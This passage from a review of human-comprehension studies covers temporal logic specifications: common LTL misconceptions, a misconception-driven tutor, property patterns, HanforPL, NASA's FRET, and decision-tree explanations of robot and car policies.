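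Students can also write a correct formula while holding a misconception. Some wrote (x U y) ∧ F y where x U y was enough. The two are equivalent, but the extra clause suggests the writer thought "until" would allow y never to happen. Greenman and colleagues found some answers like this in spot checks but didn't count them, so their figures probably understate how common the misconceptions are.

This affects any review in which people check a formula by explaining it to each other. An engineer and a customer can agree on the sentence "the motor is on until the robot arrives" but expect different behaviour. Replacing symbols with English words, as Siu and colleagues did in their text format, doesn't remove this ambiguity unless the wording also specifies what happens when the awaited event occurs and whether it must occur at all.

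### Finite traces, novices and experts

In 2024, Greenman and colleagues published a follow-up study of standard LTL and the variant for finite traces, with five data sets and more than 3,000 responses. Two sets came from students on a UK course about self-programming agents, in 2023 and 2024. A third came from a symposium on finite-trace logics in AI and research groups connected with it. The other two came from students on a US embedded systems course. They answered one questionnaire before their lecture on LTL, when they had only a textbook to learn from, and a harder one after it.

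| Task (percentage wrong) | UK students 2023 | UK students 2024 | Symposium | US students before lecture | US students after lecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace matching | 2 | 3 | 8 | 27 | 20 |
| Restating a formula | 16 | 16 | 20 | 48 | 39 |
| Writing a formula | 21 | 25 | 34 | 66 | 63 |
| Explaining why a trace fails | 20 | 4 | 22 | – | – |
| Judging whether an LTL equation also holds on finite traces | 7 | 7 | 21 | – | – |

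The groups answered different sets of questions, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Within every column, though, trace matching was easier than restating, and restating was easier than writing. (The high figures for explaining a failed trace come mostly from a multiple-choice version in which two answers could reasonably apply.)

The symposium participants made more errors than the UK students on every task, but they had only 15 minutes, while the students had just had lectures on LTL and did the questions as homework. The result therefore doesn't mean that experts understand LTL less well than students do. Still, the participants were researchers who work on this logic, and a third of their formulas were wrong.

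The embedded systems students in the last column got 39% of restatements wrong, compared with 23% in round 2 of the 2022 study, which used nearly the same questionnaire. They had attended one lecture, while the round 2 students had attended four and completed a lab and two assignments. The 2022 conclusion that people read LTL well therefore seems to depend on a fair amount of teaching.

The new data also added six categories to the catalogue:

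- **Spreading next.** Some beginners think that X X X red covers all the states up to the third one ahead, when it concerns only that state. For "red cannot stay on for three states in a row", 11 answers had the form G(¬X X X red). This formula allows R, R, R, –, which is exactly what the request forbids, and it keeps red off from the fourth state onwards.
- **Implicit prefix.** The writer describes how a good trace ends and forgets to restrict how it begins. The "exactly once" formula above is an example, and 14 people made that error.
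- **Cycle "always".** The writer expects G to apply a pattern, skip ahead and apply it again. G(blue ∧ X ¬blue) looks like alternation, but no infinite trace satisfies it, since blue would have to be both on and off in the second state. Only two people made this error.
- **Trace-split "until".** In G(green) U G(¬green), the writer wants the first half to apply only up to the switch. But "always" reaches to the end of the whole trace, so green can never switch off once it has been on.
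- **Length.** This concerns only finite traces. In G(red ⇒ X(¬red ∧ X red)), each red state requires another red state two steps later, so no finite trace in which red ever comes on can satisfy it. Seven answers missed this.
- **Last.** Some people tried to write "green is on in the final state" in standard LTL, where a trace has no final state.

The length errors matter for robots because a mission normally ends. A reviewer who learned LTL on infinite traces might read the formula in that example as a harmless blinking pattern, but on a finite run it means that the light must never come on.

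### Are violations harder to see?

Siu and colleagues reanalysed the trace-matching answers from the 2022 study to look for something like the affirmation bias in their own experiment. They separated matches, where the trace satisfies the formula, from mismatches, where it violates it. People gave significantly more right than wrong answers in every case except mismatches in the interview round. In round 2, right and wrong answers also overlapped more for mismatches than for matches. Siu and colleagues conclude that mismatches were harder to spot, and see a parallel with their participants' tendency to approve bad specifications.

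The pattern is plausible, but the parallel is weaker than it looks. The interview round had only 11 people, so the lack of a significant difference there is weak evidence that none exists. More importantly, reading "until" as weak can only cause errors on mismatches, because it makes people accept traces that the formula rejects. This misreading accounts for 29 of the 64 errors that Greenman and colleagues could explain in round 2, and for 9 of the 14 in the interviews. A test with fewer questions about weak "until" and more about exclusive "until" could have made the matches look harder.

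In validation, the same misconception makes reviewers less likely to approve a specification. A reviewer who reads "until" as weak believes the specification allows extra trajectories, some of which will probably look bad. The misconception therefore can't explain why Siu's participants approved too often. The score levels aren't comparable either, because trace matching offered two possible answers and Siu's task offered three.

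### Earlier experiments with Z

In the 1990s, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot tested whether training in a formal language protects people from everyday errors of reasoning (*Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*). Their 120 participants were university staff, students and software professionals with an average of 4.6 years' experience of Z, a specification language based on set theory and logic. Z has no temporal operators, but it shares "and", "or", "not" and "implies" with temporal logic.

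One of the four experiments tested 40 of these people on "if ... then" rules. In one task, the rule for a nuclear reactor program is that if the coolant temperature exceeds a maximum, then the reported status is not "Ok". Participants learn that the status is not "Ok" and have to choose what they can conclude about the temperature. They can conclude nothing, because the status could have another cause. But people often conclude that the coolant is too hot, an error psychologists had long known from studies with ordinary language.

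Participants were right 98% of the time when they only had to apply a rule forwards, and 83% of the time when they had to reason backwards, validly, from a false "then" part to a false "if" part. For the two kinds of invalid inference, the paper reports 85% accuracy on the kind in the reactor task and 73% on concluding that the "then" part is false because the "if" part is. But according to the paper's text and regression, the reactor kind was the hardest, with up to 45% of people making that error. The two percentages have probably been swapped, since exchanging them makes all the results agree.

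Meaningful names had an inconsistent effect. In this experiment, people were right 90% of the time with realistic content and 79% with abstract shapes and colours, but in the other three, the abstract group did better on many of the tasks. Vinter and colleagues also found signs of belief bias with realistic content, where people accept a conclusion because it fits what they already believe. A reviewer who knows how the robot is supposed to behave could easily read that behaviour into the formula.

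They then built a statistical model that predicts how likely a given person is to draw the right conclusion. It suggests that logically equivalent formulas can differ a lot in difficulty. In a specification for a missile, the rule "if the position is not the target, report a miss" requires a reader who sees a hit to reason backwards. The equivalent rule "if the report is a hit, the position is the target" lets the reader reason forwards. The model gives a novice about a 79% chance of a correct conclusion with the first wording and 97% with the second, and an expert 96% and over 99%. The model is tentative and accounts for only 18% of the variation in the data, but it covers the effect of phrasing within a single format, which the comparison of formula, text and tree left out.

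Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) report more favourable results for Z in *Formal Specification Comprehension*. Their 25 students, in the last third of a Z course, answered multiple-choice questions. They got 89% right on mathematical symbols and idioms, 79% on implications and 63% on incomplete operations, which are operations whose conditions don't cover every situation that can arise.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer take these scores as evidence that the students knew Z well enough. The order of the scores is discouraging, though, because the students were best at what the symbols mean and worst at noticing what a specification leaves open, which a reviewer has to do to find a counterexample. The exact size of that gap isn't reliable, because one badly answered question pulled down the score for incomplete operations. The students also got 83% right on a single implication, and did equally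 well when it was rewritten with "not" and "or", but got only 66% right when one implication sat inside another.

### From reading a formula to judging it

Almost everyone in these studies had some training. The embedded systems students came closest to complete beginners, but they had a textbook chapter and several days to read it. People who supervise a delivery robot will usually know less. *Eventually, Understanding* also describes a study with participants who knew essentially no LTL, but they classified traces and did not have to read formulas.

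The tasks were also easier than validation because respondents did not have to judge whether a formula matched an intent. They worked with one short formula and three on/off features, and each trace had only a few states before it began to repeat. As future work, Greenman and colleagues mention asking people to invent traces that satisfy or nearly satisfy a formula, which would be closer to what a reviewer does. Respondents also had no tool to check their ideas, although engineers often have one.

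A low error rate on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that someone can validate a specification. A high error rate is stronger evidence that they can't, because a reviewer who misreads a formula will judge it correctly only by luck. None of these surveys gave the same people a validation task, so nobody knows how much of the poor performance in Siu's experiment came from misreading operators and how much from failing to search for counterexamples.

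### Does teaching remove the misconceptions?

Ordinary teaching doesn't seem to be enough to prevent misreadings. The students in rounds 2 and 4 of the 2022 study took the same course a year apart, with similar material, and had almost identical error rates. Siu and colleagues, citing Vinter's work, report that short courses helped people read Z but not interpret it correctly, and that years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training.

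In the embedded systems course, spreading next appeared in 17 answers before the lecture and 6 after it. Weak "until" dropped from 15 answers to 11, while the number of respondents fell from 31 to 24. The answers were anonymous and the second questionnaire was harder, so this is weak evidence either way. The UK results are more encouraging. In 2023, students there answered 92% of the standard LTL questions correctly after one lecture, but they were in their final year or a master's programme and had chosen a course built around temporal logic.

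The most direct attempt to correct these errors is the LTL Tutor, a free website that Prasad, Greenman and colleagues built from the catalogue and describe in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (2025). Learners choose the formula that fits an English sentence, or say which traces satisfy a formula. The program makes the wrong options by changing the correct formula in ways that match known misconceptions. For example, removing the "always" (G) from G(e ⇒ F h) gives an option that attracts people who assume "always" is implied.

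After a wrong answer, learners see a trace that satisfies either their formula or the right one, but not both. After at least five wrong answers, they also get a short text that describes their most likely misconception and explains why it is wrong. The program then chooses more questions that test the same point.

By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. The most common type of error, 29% of the total, involved an assumed or missing "always". The average user answered about nine questions and got two wrong, so many people probably never saw the explanation of their misconception.

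The tutor may also be failing to detect the weak "until" misconception. Its published rule for this turns α U β into (α U β) ∧ F β, which is equivalent to the original because "until" already requires β to happen. The program discards equivalent formulas, so the rule can't produce a wrong answer option. This could be why weak "until", one of the most common errors in the earlier surveys, isn't among the tutor's top three.

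The 2025 paper doesn't measure whether learners improve. In their 2026 talk, Prasad and colleagues address the question with a regression that predicts correct answers from the student, the formula's difficulty and the number of questions answered so far. This is a sensible way to look for progress within the tutor, but there is no comparison group that practised without the targeted feedback, so scores could rise because people get used to the question format. To find out whether a misconception is gone, someone would have to test the same learners weeks later on formulas the tutor didn't generate.

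## Experiments comparing formulas with restricted English

Greenman and colleagues catalogued ways that people misread LTL's operators, and a word-for-word English translation can be misread in the same ways. Restricted English replaces the operators with a small set of fixed sentence patterns, each with an exact logical meaning, so people can work with the sentences while a program works with the corresponding formulas. Experiments on such sentences have had more favourable results than the comparison of formulas, text and trees.

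### Property specification patterns

Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published the best-known set of property specification patterns in the late 1990s. They collected common kinds of temporal requirement and gave each one a name and a translation into LTL and other logics. A pattern describes what has to happen, and a scope limits it to part of the run.

Some of the translations need one more LTL operator, weak until. The formula p W q holds if p U q holds or if p stays true forever. Many people mistakenly give U this meaning.

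| Pattern | LTL for the whole run | LTL with the scope "after s" |
|---|---|---|
| a never occurs | G ¬a | G(s ⇒ G ¬a) |
| a occurs | F a | (¬s) W (s ∧ F a) |
| a leads-to b | G(a ⇒ F b) | G(s ⇒ G(a ⇒ F b)) |
| a precedes b | (¬b) W a | (¬s) W (s ∧ ((¬b) W a)) |

A scope such as "after s" in "after s [a precedes b]" adds two words to the sentence, but the formula then needs a second W around the first. Other scopes cover the time before s and the periods between two events. "After s until t" covers the same periods as "between s and t", plus any period that starts with s and is never ended by t.

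Without its deadlines, the corridor robot's duty to come home after visiting the flag looks like this:

after flag [home occurs]

On its own, "home occurs" stands for F home. The scope moves the starting point to the first step at which the robot is at the flag, which gives:

(¬flag) W (flag ∧ F home)

The robot stays away from the flag forever, or until a step at which it is at the flag and will get home later. To translate a formula such as G(flag ⇒ F home) back into English, a reader can find the same shape in the table and read it as "flag leads-to home". This is stricter than the "after" version because it requires a return home after every visit to the flag, not just one. A robot that visits the flag, goes home, then returns to the flag and parks there satisfies only the "after" version. The corridor's owner asked for only one return. Some formulas, such as G(a ⇒ X X b), can't be translated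 back this way because they don't match any of the basic patterns.

### Reading patterns and reading formulas

Czepa and Zdun (2020), in *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, ran two controlled experiments with 216 students in total. They randomly assigned each student to LTL, to the patterns or to Event Processing Language (EPL), which programmers use to watch a stream of events. An EPL rule starts with a truth value, which its queries change when they find certain sequences of events. To require that a comes before b, a programmer can start the rule as satisfied and have a query switch it to violated if b arrives without an earlier a.

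The students judged whether a given truth value was correct for a property and a trace. This is trace matching, except that Czepa's group distinguishes four truth values for a system that is still running. For example, if *a* has happened and *b* hasn't, "*a* leads-to *b*" is only temporarily violated, since *b* may still happen.

Students understood the patterns best and LTL worst, with EPL in between. The differences were statistically significant and reproducible. Response times also differed significantly in most comparisons. Novices and moderately advanced students understood the specifications about equally well. Students were randomly assigned to a language, so differences in background are unlikely to explain the differences between languages. The comparison favours the patterns in one respect, because it can only include requirements that the patterns can express.

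However, patterns have no clear advantage over ordinary English. Czepa, Tran and colleagues, in *On the Understandability of Semantic Constraints for Behavioral Software Architecture Compliance*, gave 190 students four rules about how software components may behave, with four traces for each rule. One group read the rules in ordinary English, one in a language based on the patterns, and one in a cause-and-effect language derived from EPL. The ordinary English group got 73% right, the pattern group 79% and the cause-and-effect group 77%. None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests.

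Czepa and colleagues conclude that the three are equally well suited, which is a little too strong. With just over 60 people per group and such varied scores, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of less than about 8 percentage points. The 6-point gap between patterns and English would have been significant if it had been the only test (p = 0.028). The data are compatible with no difference or a moderate advantage for patterns, but make it unlikely that patterns are much harder to read than English.

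In one of their examples, the translation changes the rule's meaning. The English rule allows a component to call only components one layer beneath it. The pattern version forbids calls to a higher layer and calls that skip a layer, so it still allows calls within the same layer. A student who understood both versions perfectly could therefore give different answers about the same trace.

### Writing specifications

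In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language*, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019) tested how well people write specifications in the same three languages. The 215 participants were bachelor's and master's students in Vienna, each again using one language. They received training material a week in advance and could use it during the session. The five tasks came from bank lending, hospital treatment and building renovation. In one, contractors have to hand out a leaflet about lead paint before starting work on certain old buildings.

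Three experts spent about half a year grading every answer separately for grammar and meaning. They excluded eight participants, including some who had used the wrong language. The table gives the average scores for meaning.

| Group | LTL | EPL | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students (145) | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| Master's students (62) | 31% | 50% | 47% |
| Those with at least a year in industry (59) | 31% | 44% | 49% |

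(The last row overlaps with the other two.)

Patterns have a large advantage over LTL. A randomly chosen bachelor's student using patterns scores higher for meaning than one using LTL about 84% of the time (Cliff's delta, the chance of scoring higher minus the chance of scoring lower, is 0.69). For master's students the figure is 78% (0.56). The small differences between patterns and EPL among master's students and people with industry experience were not significant, and neither were any of the differences in working time.

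The LTL groups scored about 57% for grammar, roughly twice their score for meaning, so many of their formulas were well formed but wrong. Czepa and colleagues illustrate this with the rule that activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened. The formula F activity1 ∧ F activity2 is grammatical but does not express the rule at all. The answer they give as correct, (¬activity2) U activity1, is not quite right either. It should use W instead of U, because U requires activity 1 to happen at some point, so a run in which neither activity takes place obeys the rule but violates the formula.

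Confidence was a poor guide to correctness here too. Among bachelor's students, the pattern group scored much higher for meaning than the LTL group, but students agreed that the translation was correct in similar shares of their ratings (37% in the pattern group and about 35% in the LTL group). Patterns made writing much easier than LTL did, but the pattern group still got only half marks, so most people would still need someone to check the result.

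### How people read the Hanfor patterns

Later pattern languages add time limits. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues studied one of these, HanforPL, which has sentences such as "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second". They recruited mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, through their own contacts and contacts at a car manufacturer. For each of 17 patterns, participants said whether each of four diagrams of R and S switching on and off over time fulfilled the sentence, making 68 yes-or-no questions in total. The researchers analysed the answers of 36 participants, after removing one who had misunderstood the task.

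The 26 people with no training in HanforPL got 75% right, and the 10 with some training got 79%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Guessing would give 50%. Self-rated experience with formal logic was much more strongly related to the score, with a correlation of 0.65, so it accounts for about 42% of the variation between people. Experience in requirements engineering had no significant correlation with the score. The link with logic experience is a concern for a language that is supposed to make logic accessible to people who don't know any. Only six participants rated their experience of logic below the middle of the scale.

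Henkel and colleagues consider the language understandable even without training. They deliberately chose many diagrams that test ambiguous phrases, and participants did better on the patterns that engineers use most often. Nearly everyone (99%) understood "it is always the case that R holds". However, the study used single letters where real requirements contain longer expressions, and the researchers expect scores could be much lower in practice.

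An average over single diagrams also overstates how well people would do as reviewers, because a reviewer needs to know everything a sentence allows. The share of people who judged all four diagrams for a pattern correctly can't be higher than the share who judged its hardest diagram correctly. For 12 of the 17 patterns, that limit is 58% or less.

#### "Once R becomes satisfied"

Suppose a rule requires that once R becomes satisfied, it holds for at least 2 seconds. A diagram starts with R already on, and R goes off after 1 second and stays off. In HanforPL, R "becomes satisfied" only when it changes from off to on during the run. That never happens here, so the diagram fulfils the rule. Someone who assumes that R came on just as the diagram began will answer that the diagram breaks the rule, because R went off too early.

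Only 11% to 17% of participants answered the four questions of this kind correctly. That is far worse than guessing, so most must have shared the same alternative reading. Experience with logic hardly helped, as only 13% to 20% of the more experienced group answered correctly. Henkel and colleagues suggest that people thought of a real system, which has a state before the diagram starts, and filled in whatever earlier state would make the change happen. Participants had little trouble with the rest of the phrase, and between 78% and 97% understood that the rule applies every time R comes on.

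When more than four out of five people reject a definition, including most of those who know logic, changing the wording or the definition makes more sense than blaming the readers.

#### "If R holds, then S holds as well"

This sentence has the same meaning as "R implies S". For example, a rule might require a robot's warning light to be on (S) if the robot is carrying a parcel (R). A robot with its light on and no parcel obeys this rule, because the rule requires nothing when there is no parcel. But 36% of participants saw a violation in a diagram where S held without R, and nine of the 36 participants made this error on both questions that tested it. They apparently read the sentence as also requiring R whenever S holds, as if the light were allowed on only when there is a parcel.

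Of the six people with little or no background in logic, only one got each of these questions right, compared with 73% and 70% of the others. Six people are too few for a reliable percentage, but the error is consistent with Vinter and colleagues' finding that people drew invalid conclusions from "if ... then" rules in Z. This error can also lead a reviewer to approve a bad specification. If the owner wants the light off when the robot is empty, someone who reads the rule both ways will think it already covers that.

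#### One phrase with two definitions

While preparing the study, Henkel and colleagues noticed that HanforPL was inconsistent. "R holds after at most 5 seconds" requires R to stay on from then on, but "if R holds, then S holds after at most 5 seconds" only requires S to come on for a while. Participants mostly read the conditional sentence as intended (89% and 92% on the questions that tested this), but only 53% expected R to stay on in the first sentence. The researchers left the inconsistency in to see which reading people preferred, and then proposed adding the word "persistently" where a condition has to last.

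Participants also had trouble when the trigger and the response happened at the same time. If R and S come on together, S has arrived within the allowed second, but only 47% accepted this in the basic version of the pattern. People seem to expect a response to come after its trigger.

### NASA's FRET

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) offers more help than a list of patterns. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, describes how users write requirements in a restricted English called FRETISH and the tool returns a text explanation, a diagram and temporal logic formulas. Users can then simulate the formulas to check that they express the intended requirements.

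A FRETISH sentence has to name a component and a response, joined by "shall". Its author can add a mode of operation, a condition, a probability and a time. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, wrote this one for a robot that helps people get dressed:

Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped

With shorter names, FRET translates it as:

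G( (¬lost ∧ X lost) ⇒ X stopped ) ∧ (lost ⇒ stopped)

The part before the last "and" covers when the robot loses track of the user. The last part covers a robot that has no view of the user when it starts. FRET's "upon" therefore includes the starting state, as most of Henkel's participants expected of "once R becomes satisfied". HanforPL excludes that state. Because both sentences sound the same in English, an engineer moving from one tool to the other could drop a safety requirement without noticing.

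FRET requirements can also be misread. If a requirement gives no timing, the response only has to happen eventually, so "Robot shall satisfy motion_stopped" allows the robot to keep moving for an hour before it stops. In FRET, "after" a mode means after that mode has ended, whereas in the property specification patterns "after s" starts when s first occurs. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, list 560 combinations of scope, condition, timing and probability, each with its own translation. Their translation rules used the wrong kind of "before" for modes that may never end, and they found the error only through an automated check.

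The evidence from users is opinion and experience. In *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), an industrial partner who worked on requirements for an aircraft engine controller called the FRETISH versions "much more clear" than the originals and found the tool very easy to use. Mavridou's industrial partner was also positive and thought the learning period was short, but warned that novices need more than intuition to understand conditions and modes. That partner was already an expert in formal logic, so the warning is an expert's guess about novices. Mavridou and colleagues leave studying usability to future work. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) recommend the tool after using it in four case studies, none of which compared readers who had FRET's diagrams with readers who did not.

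Chakraborty and colleagues' study of a dressing robot comes closest to a real validation exercise. They turned 146 requirements from a hazard analysis into 117 different FRETISH sentences, and an expert on the robot and an expert on FRET checked every sentence. The team spent about ten hours with the robot expert clearing up vague wording. For example, they settled that "timely" meant 30 seconds in one requirement and 5 time steps in another. They did not systematically record how many first versions had to change, so there is no error rate.

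Even after experts had reviewed the sentences individually, a program found contradictions between them. One sentence required the robot to confirm a command as soon as it was ambiguous or risky. Two others required it to use several channels of communication before confirming a command when speech was incomplete or the room too noisy. Each sentence is clear enough on its own, but a robot could not always obey all three.

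The best experimental evidence that diagrams help comes from studies of SysML, a modelling language for engineers. A team including Staron, Burden and Heldal tested 87 students in an experiment and its replication, and found that they understood requirements significantly better when the documents included SysML diagrams. The diagrams did not affect how long the students took. The benefit may not carry over to FRET's diagrams, which show when a single requirement applies, whereas SysML requirement diagrams mainly show how requirements relate to each other.

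### Why patterns helped when literal text did not

Siu and colleagues detected no advantage for reviewers in using indented English instead of formulas, while Czepa and Zdun found a clear advantage for patterns. The two results are compatible because the experiments gave people different tasks and different material to read.

Czepa and Zdun's students judged one property against one trace at a time. Siu's participants had to decide whether every plan that met a specification would win a game, and nobody gave them the plans. Someone who reads each sentence correctly can still fail at that. In pattern form, again without deadlines, the original corridor specification would be:

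- flag occurs
- home occurs
- cell5 never occurs

A reader shown the parked robot's trajectory would have little trouble confirming that it satisfies all three sentences, but nothing in the sentences would lead them to think of that robot in the first place. Patterns might help a little, because an author who has to choose a scope for "home occurs" may stop to ask when the robot should be home, though none of these experiments tested this.

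The studies also used different kinds of English. Siu's text format replaced each symbol with words and kept the structure of the formula. A literal version of (¬b) W a would be something like "b is false until a is true, or b is false forever", and the reader still has to work out what that means. The pattern "a precedes b" states the meaning directly. The ordinary English rules in the study with 190 students also stated each requirement as a whole, and the students who read them did about as well as those given patterns. This supports the idea that people benefit when a sentence states the combined meaning of the operators, but only indirectly, because that study had no group that read formulas or literal translations.

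Either of these differences between the experiments might explain the results, but this is conjecture, and other explanations are possible. Siu's participants read STL, with a time interval on every operator, while the original property specification patterns have no time limits. Siu's experiment could also have been too small to detect a moderate advantage for text.

An experiment could separate the two main explanations by showing people the same specifications as formulas, literal text and patterns, and asking them to do both trace matching and validation. If people did better at trace matching with patterns than with literal text, the likely reason would be how patterns organise meaning. If that advantage disappeared in validation, the remaining difficulty would probably be finding counterexamples.

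## Experiments on decision trees as descriptions of behaviour

Unlike restricted English, which rewords each requirement, a decision tree can keep the wording and change how the requirements are combined. Each question in the tree is whether a trajectory satisfies one temporal condition, and the answer leads to another question or to a verdict.

A path that ends in "allowed" is a conjunction in which every condition answered "yes" holds and every condition answered "no" fails. A trajectory only has to follow one such path, so the tree is the disjunction of those paths. The formula that Siu and colleagues quote from a learning program, (A ∧ B) ∨ (¬A ∧ C), can be written as a tree that starts with A, then goes to B after a "yes" or C after a "no".

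In that formula, A is G[470,491](z < 1.69), so a "no" answer means that z was at least 1.69 at some moment in the interval. A failed "always" becomes an "eventually", and vice versa. Readers who follow a "no" branch have to make that switch themselves.

### What a tree does to the size of a specification

The corridor robot's tree has three questions in a row and a single path to "allowed". It is no bigger than the formula, but that path contains the same three conditions, so the tree makes it no easier for a reviewer to work out which behaviour is allowed.

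Trees grow when a specification offers alternatives. Suppose a delivery robot may either reach the front desk within 60 seconds and ring the bell within 70, or reach the locker within 60 seconds and shut it within 90. The formula is (a1 ∧ b1) ∨ (a2 ∧ b2), with four conditions. The tree needs six questions:

```
Does the robot reach the desk within 60 seconds?
├─ yes: Does it ring the bell within 70 seconds?
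│       ├─ yes: allowed
│       └─ no:  Does it reach the locker within 60 seconds?
│               ├─ yes: Does it shut the locker within 90 seconds?
│               │       ├─ yes: allowed
│               │       └─ no:  forbidden
│               └─ no:  forbidden
└─ no:  Does it reach the locker within 60 seconds?
        ├─ yes: Does it shut the locker within 90 seconds?
        │       ├─ yes: allowed
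        │       └─ no:  forbidden
        └─ no:  forbidden
```

The locker questions appear twice because the robot can fail the desk option in two ways, and the locker option is still open after either. Each further alternative puts two new questions at the top and a copy of the old tree under each of the two ways of failing them, so a tree of N questions becomes one of 2N + 2. A tree for n alternatives therefore has 2^(n+1) − 2 questions, while the formula has 2n conditions. For five alternatives, the tree has 62 questions and the formula has 10 conditions, and for ten the numbers are 2,046 and 20.

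Changing the order of the questions doesn't keep the tree small. With n pairs, there are 2^n cases in which exactly one condition in each pair fails, and all of them are forbidden. Each needs its own "forbidden" ending, because the answers leading to it have to identify the failed condition in every pair. With ten pairs, any tree therefore has at least 1,024 such endings.

This assumes that any combination of answers can occur. If the robot can't reach both the desk and the locker within 60 seconds, the upper pair of locker questions is unnecessary and the tree has only four questions. A designer can also ask about a whole alternative at once ("does it reach the desk in time and ring the bell in time?"), which takes only n questions but makes each one a small formula. Another option is to have the two "no" branches lead to one shared copy of the locker questions, which takes 2n questions,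 but the result is no longer a tree.

A tree makes it easy to follow one case. With ten alternatives, a reader checking one trajectory answers at most 20 of the 2,046 questions. Surveying everything the tree allows is much harder, because a tree for n alternatives has 2^n − 1 paths to "allowed", or 1,023 for ten alternatives. Even in the small example, the reader has to notice that two of the three allowed paths describe the same locker delivery.

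### Programs that learn trees from trajectories

Siu and colleagues included trees in their experiment partly because programs that learn STL from data already produce them. Bombara, Vasile and colleagues described one such method in *A Decision Tree Approach to Data Classification using Signal Temporal Logic* (2016). It starts from trajectories that someone has labelled as showing the desired behaviour or not, such as the tracks of ships that did or didn't keep to a safe route. The program has a list of simple conditions with blanks for the numbers, such as "x stays below … from time … to time …". It searches for the condition and numbers that best separate the two labels, splits the trajectories by whether they meet that condition, and repeats the search within each group. The paths that end in "desired" together form an STL formula. Bombara and Belta (2021), in *Offline and Online Learning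 of Signal Temporal Logic Formulae Using Decision Trees*, extended the approach to trajectories that arrive over time.

*Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) points out that the list of conditions limits what a question can express. The labelled examples also limit which questions the program finds. If nobody recorded a robot parking at the flag, nothing in the data would lead the program to a question that excludes that behaviour.

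In *Classification of Time-Series Data Using Boosted Decision Trees* (2021), Aasi, Vasile and colleagues say that most existing algorithms either classify real data poorly or produce specifications too long and complicated to interpret. They look for short trees and regain accuracy by boosting, which means training a series of small models, each with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and combining their votes. Each tree is easy to understand, but the classification depends on all of them. *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification* (2024) instead treats the whole tree as one optimisation problem and rewards both correct classification and a small number of questions.

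Siu and colleagues found only one explicit attempt to make learned specifications easier to interpret, by Aasi and colleagues. Siu and colleagues call shortness a reasonable rule of thumb, but point out that Aasi's paper contains no evidence from human readers that it works.

### Tables, trees and rules

Most of the evidence about readers comes from other kinds of tree. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) had people solve problems using classification models, which sort single cases into classes. They measured accuracy, speed and confidence for decision tables, binary trees and two kinds of rule. Participants did best with tables on all three measures and also found them the easiest to use. Tables may have done well because they lay out the combinations side by side, but a full table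 for the delivery robot's four conditions already has 16 columns.

Piltaver and colleagues (2014) argue in *Comprehensibility of classification trees* that measures based only on a tree's size are too simple. For *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), they collected answers to 98 questions from 69 people and found that the most important factor in comprehensibility was how far down the tree a reader had to go to answer. This fits the difference between a question about one trajectory, which involves a single path, and a question about everything the tree allows, which can involve its deepest path.

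*Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (2024) tested how well people understand attack-defence trees, which security engineers use to break an attack into steps and countermeasures. Participants got about 77% of the questions right overall, but some questions were again much harder than others. They scored 91% on understanding a tree in context, 78% out of context, and 61% on questions that required them to transfer what they had understood. No group worked from text or formulas, so the experiment can't show whether trees helped compared with those formats.

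### Predicting what a car will do

*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) is the best direct comparison of trees and text. The study used a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The car's policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, was a complete decision tree three questions deep. Each of 231 online participants saw the policy in only one of four forms: the tree, a paragraph generated from a template, a simplified and indented version of that text, or a program of if-else statements. All four forms contained the same information.

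Participants watched a one-minute video of the car and then four eight-second clips. After each clip they chose what the car would do next from five options, such as moving right and speeding up. They then answered the four questions again with the explanation in front of them.

With the explanation, the tree group got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than the group with simplified text, and 1.1 more than the group with the template paragraph. These are big differences on a four-question test, although the margin of error on the larger one runs from about 0.5 to 2. Simplifying and indenting the text doesn't seem to have helped, since both text groups scored about equally far below the tree group.

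Tambwekar and Gombolay also scored how much answers improved after the explanation, giving more weight to confident answers. On a scale from −8 to 8, the improvement was 2.5 points greater with the tree than with the simplified text, and 1.4 points greater with the program than with the text.

Despite these results, participants rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program, and the program as harder to use than the other three formats. One participant, quoted in an earlier version of the paper, *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023), called the program "functionally useless", although programs had improved predictions more than the simplified text did. No participant saw more than one format, so the ratings come from separate groups, not from people comparing the formats directly.

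Tambwekar and Gombolay report that people with little computer science experience did relatively better with the simplified text than with the tree. This probably means that the tree's lead was smaller among novices, not that text beat it, because only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience. Even if all 46 had scored four questions higher with the tree, the overall average would have risen by only 0.8, less than the tree's actual lead.

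Participants predicted a few actions in one situation at a time. They had the whole policy but were not asked whether it was good or whether it could ever cause a crash. In the opening video, some saw the car crash and others saw it reach the finish line. Seeing the crash worsened people's attitude towards the car but did not detectably affect their predictions.

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) comes a little closer to reviewing, because some of its explanations were wrong. Participants guided a self-driving car through a simulated city. The car gave them directions, along with explanations in the form of written descriptions, decision trees or feature-importance maps, and they had a correct map of the city to compare these with. The formats differed in popularity and in how well participants performed with them, and participants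 did not always do best with the format they preferred. Again, each decision concerned a single turn, not the car's whole policy.

### Working alongside a robot in Minecraft

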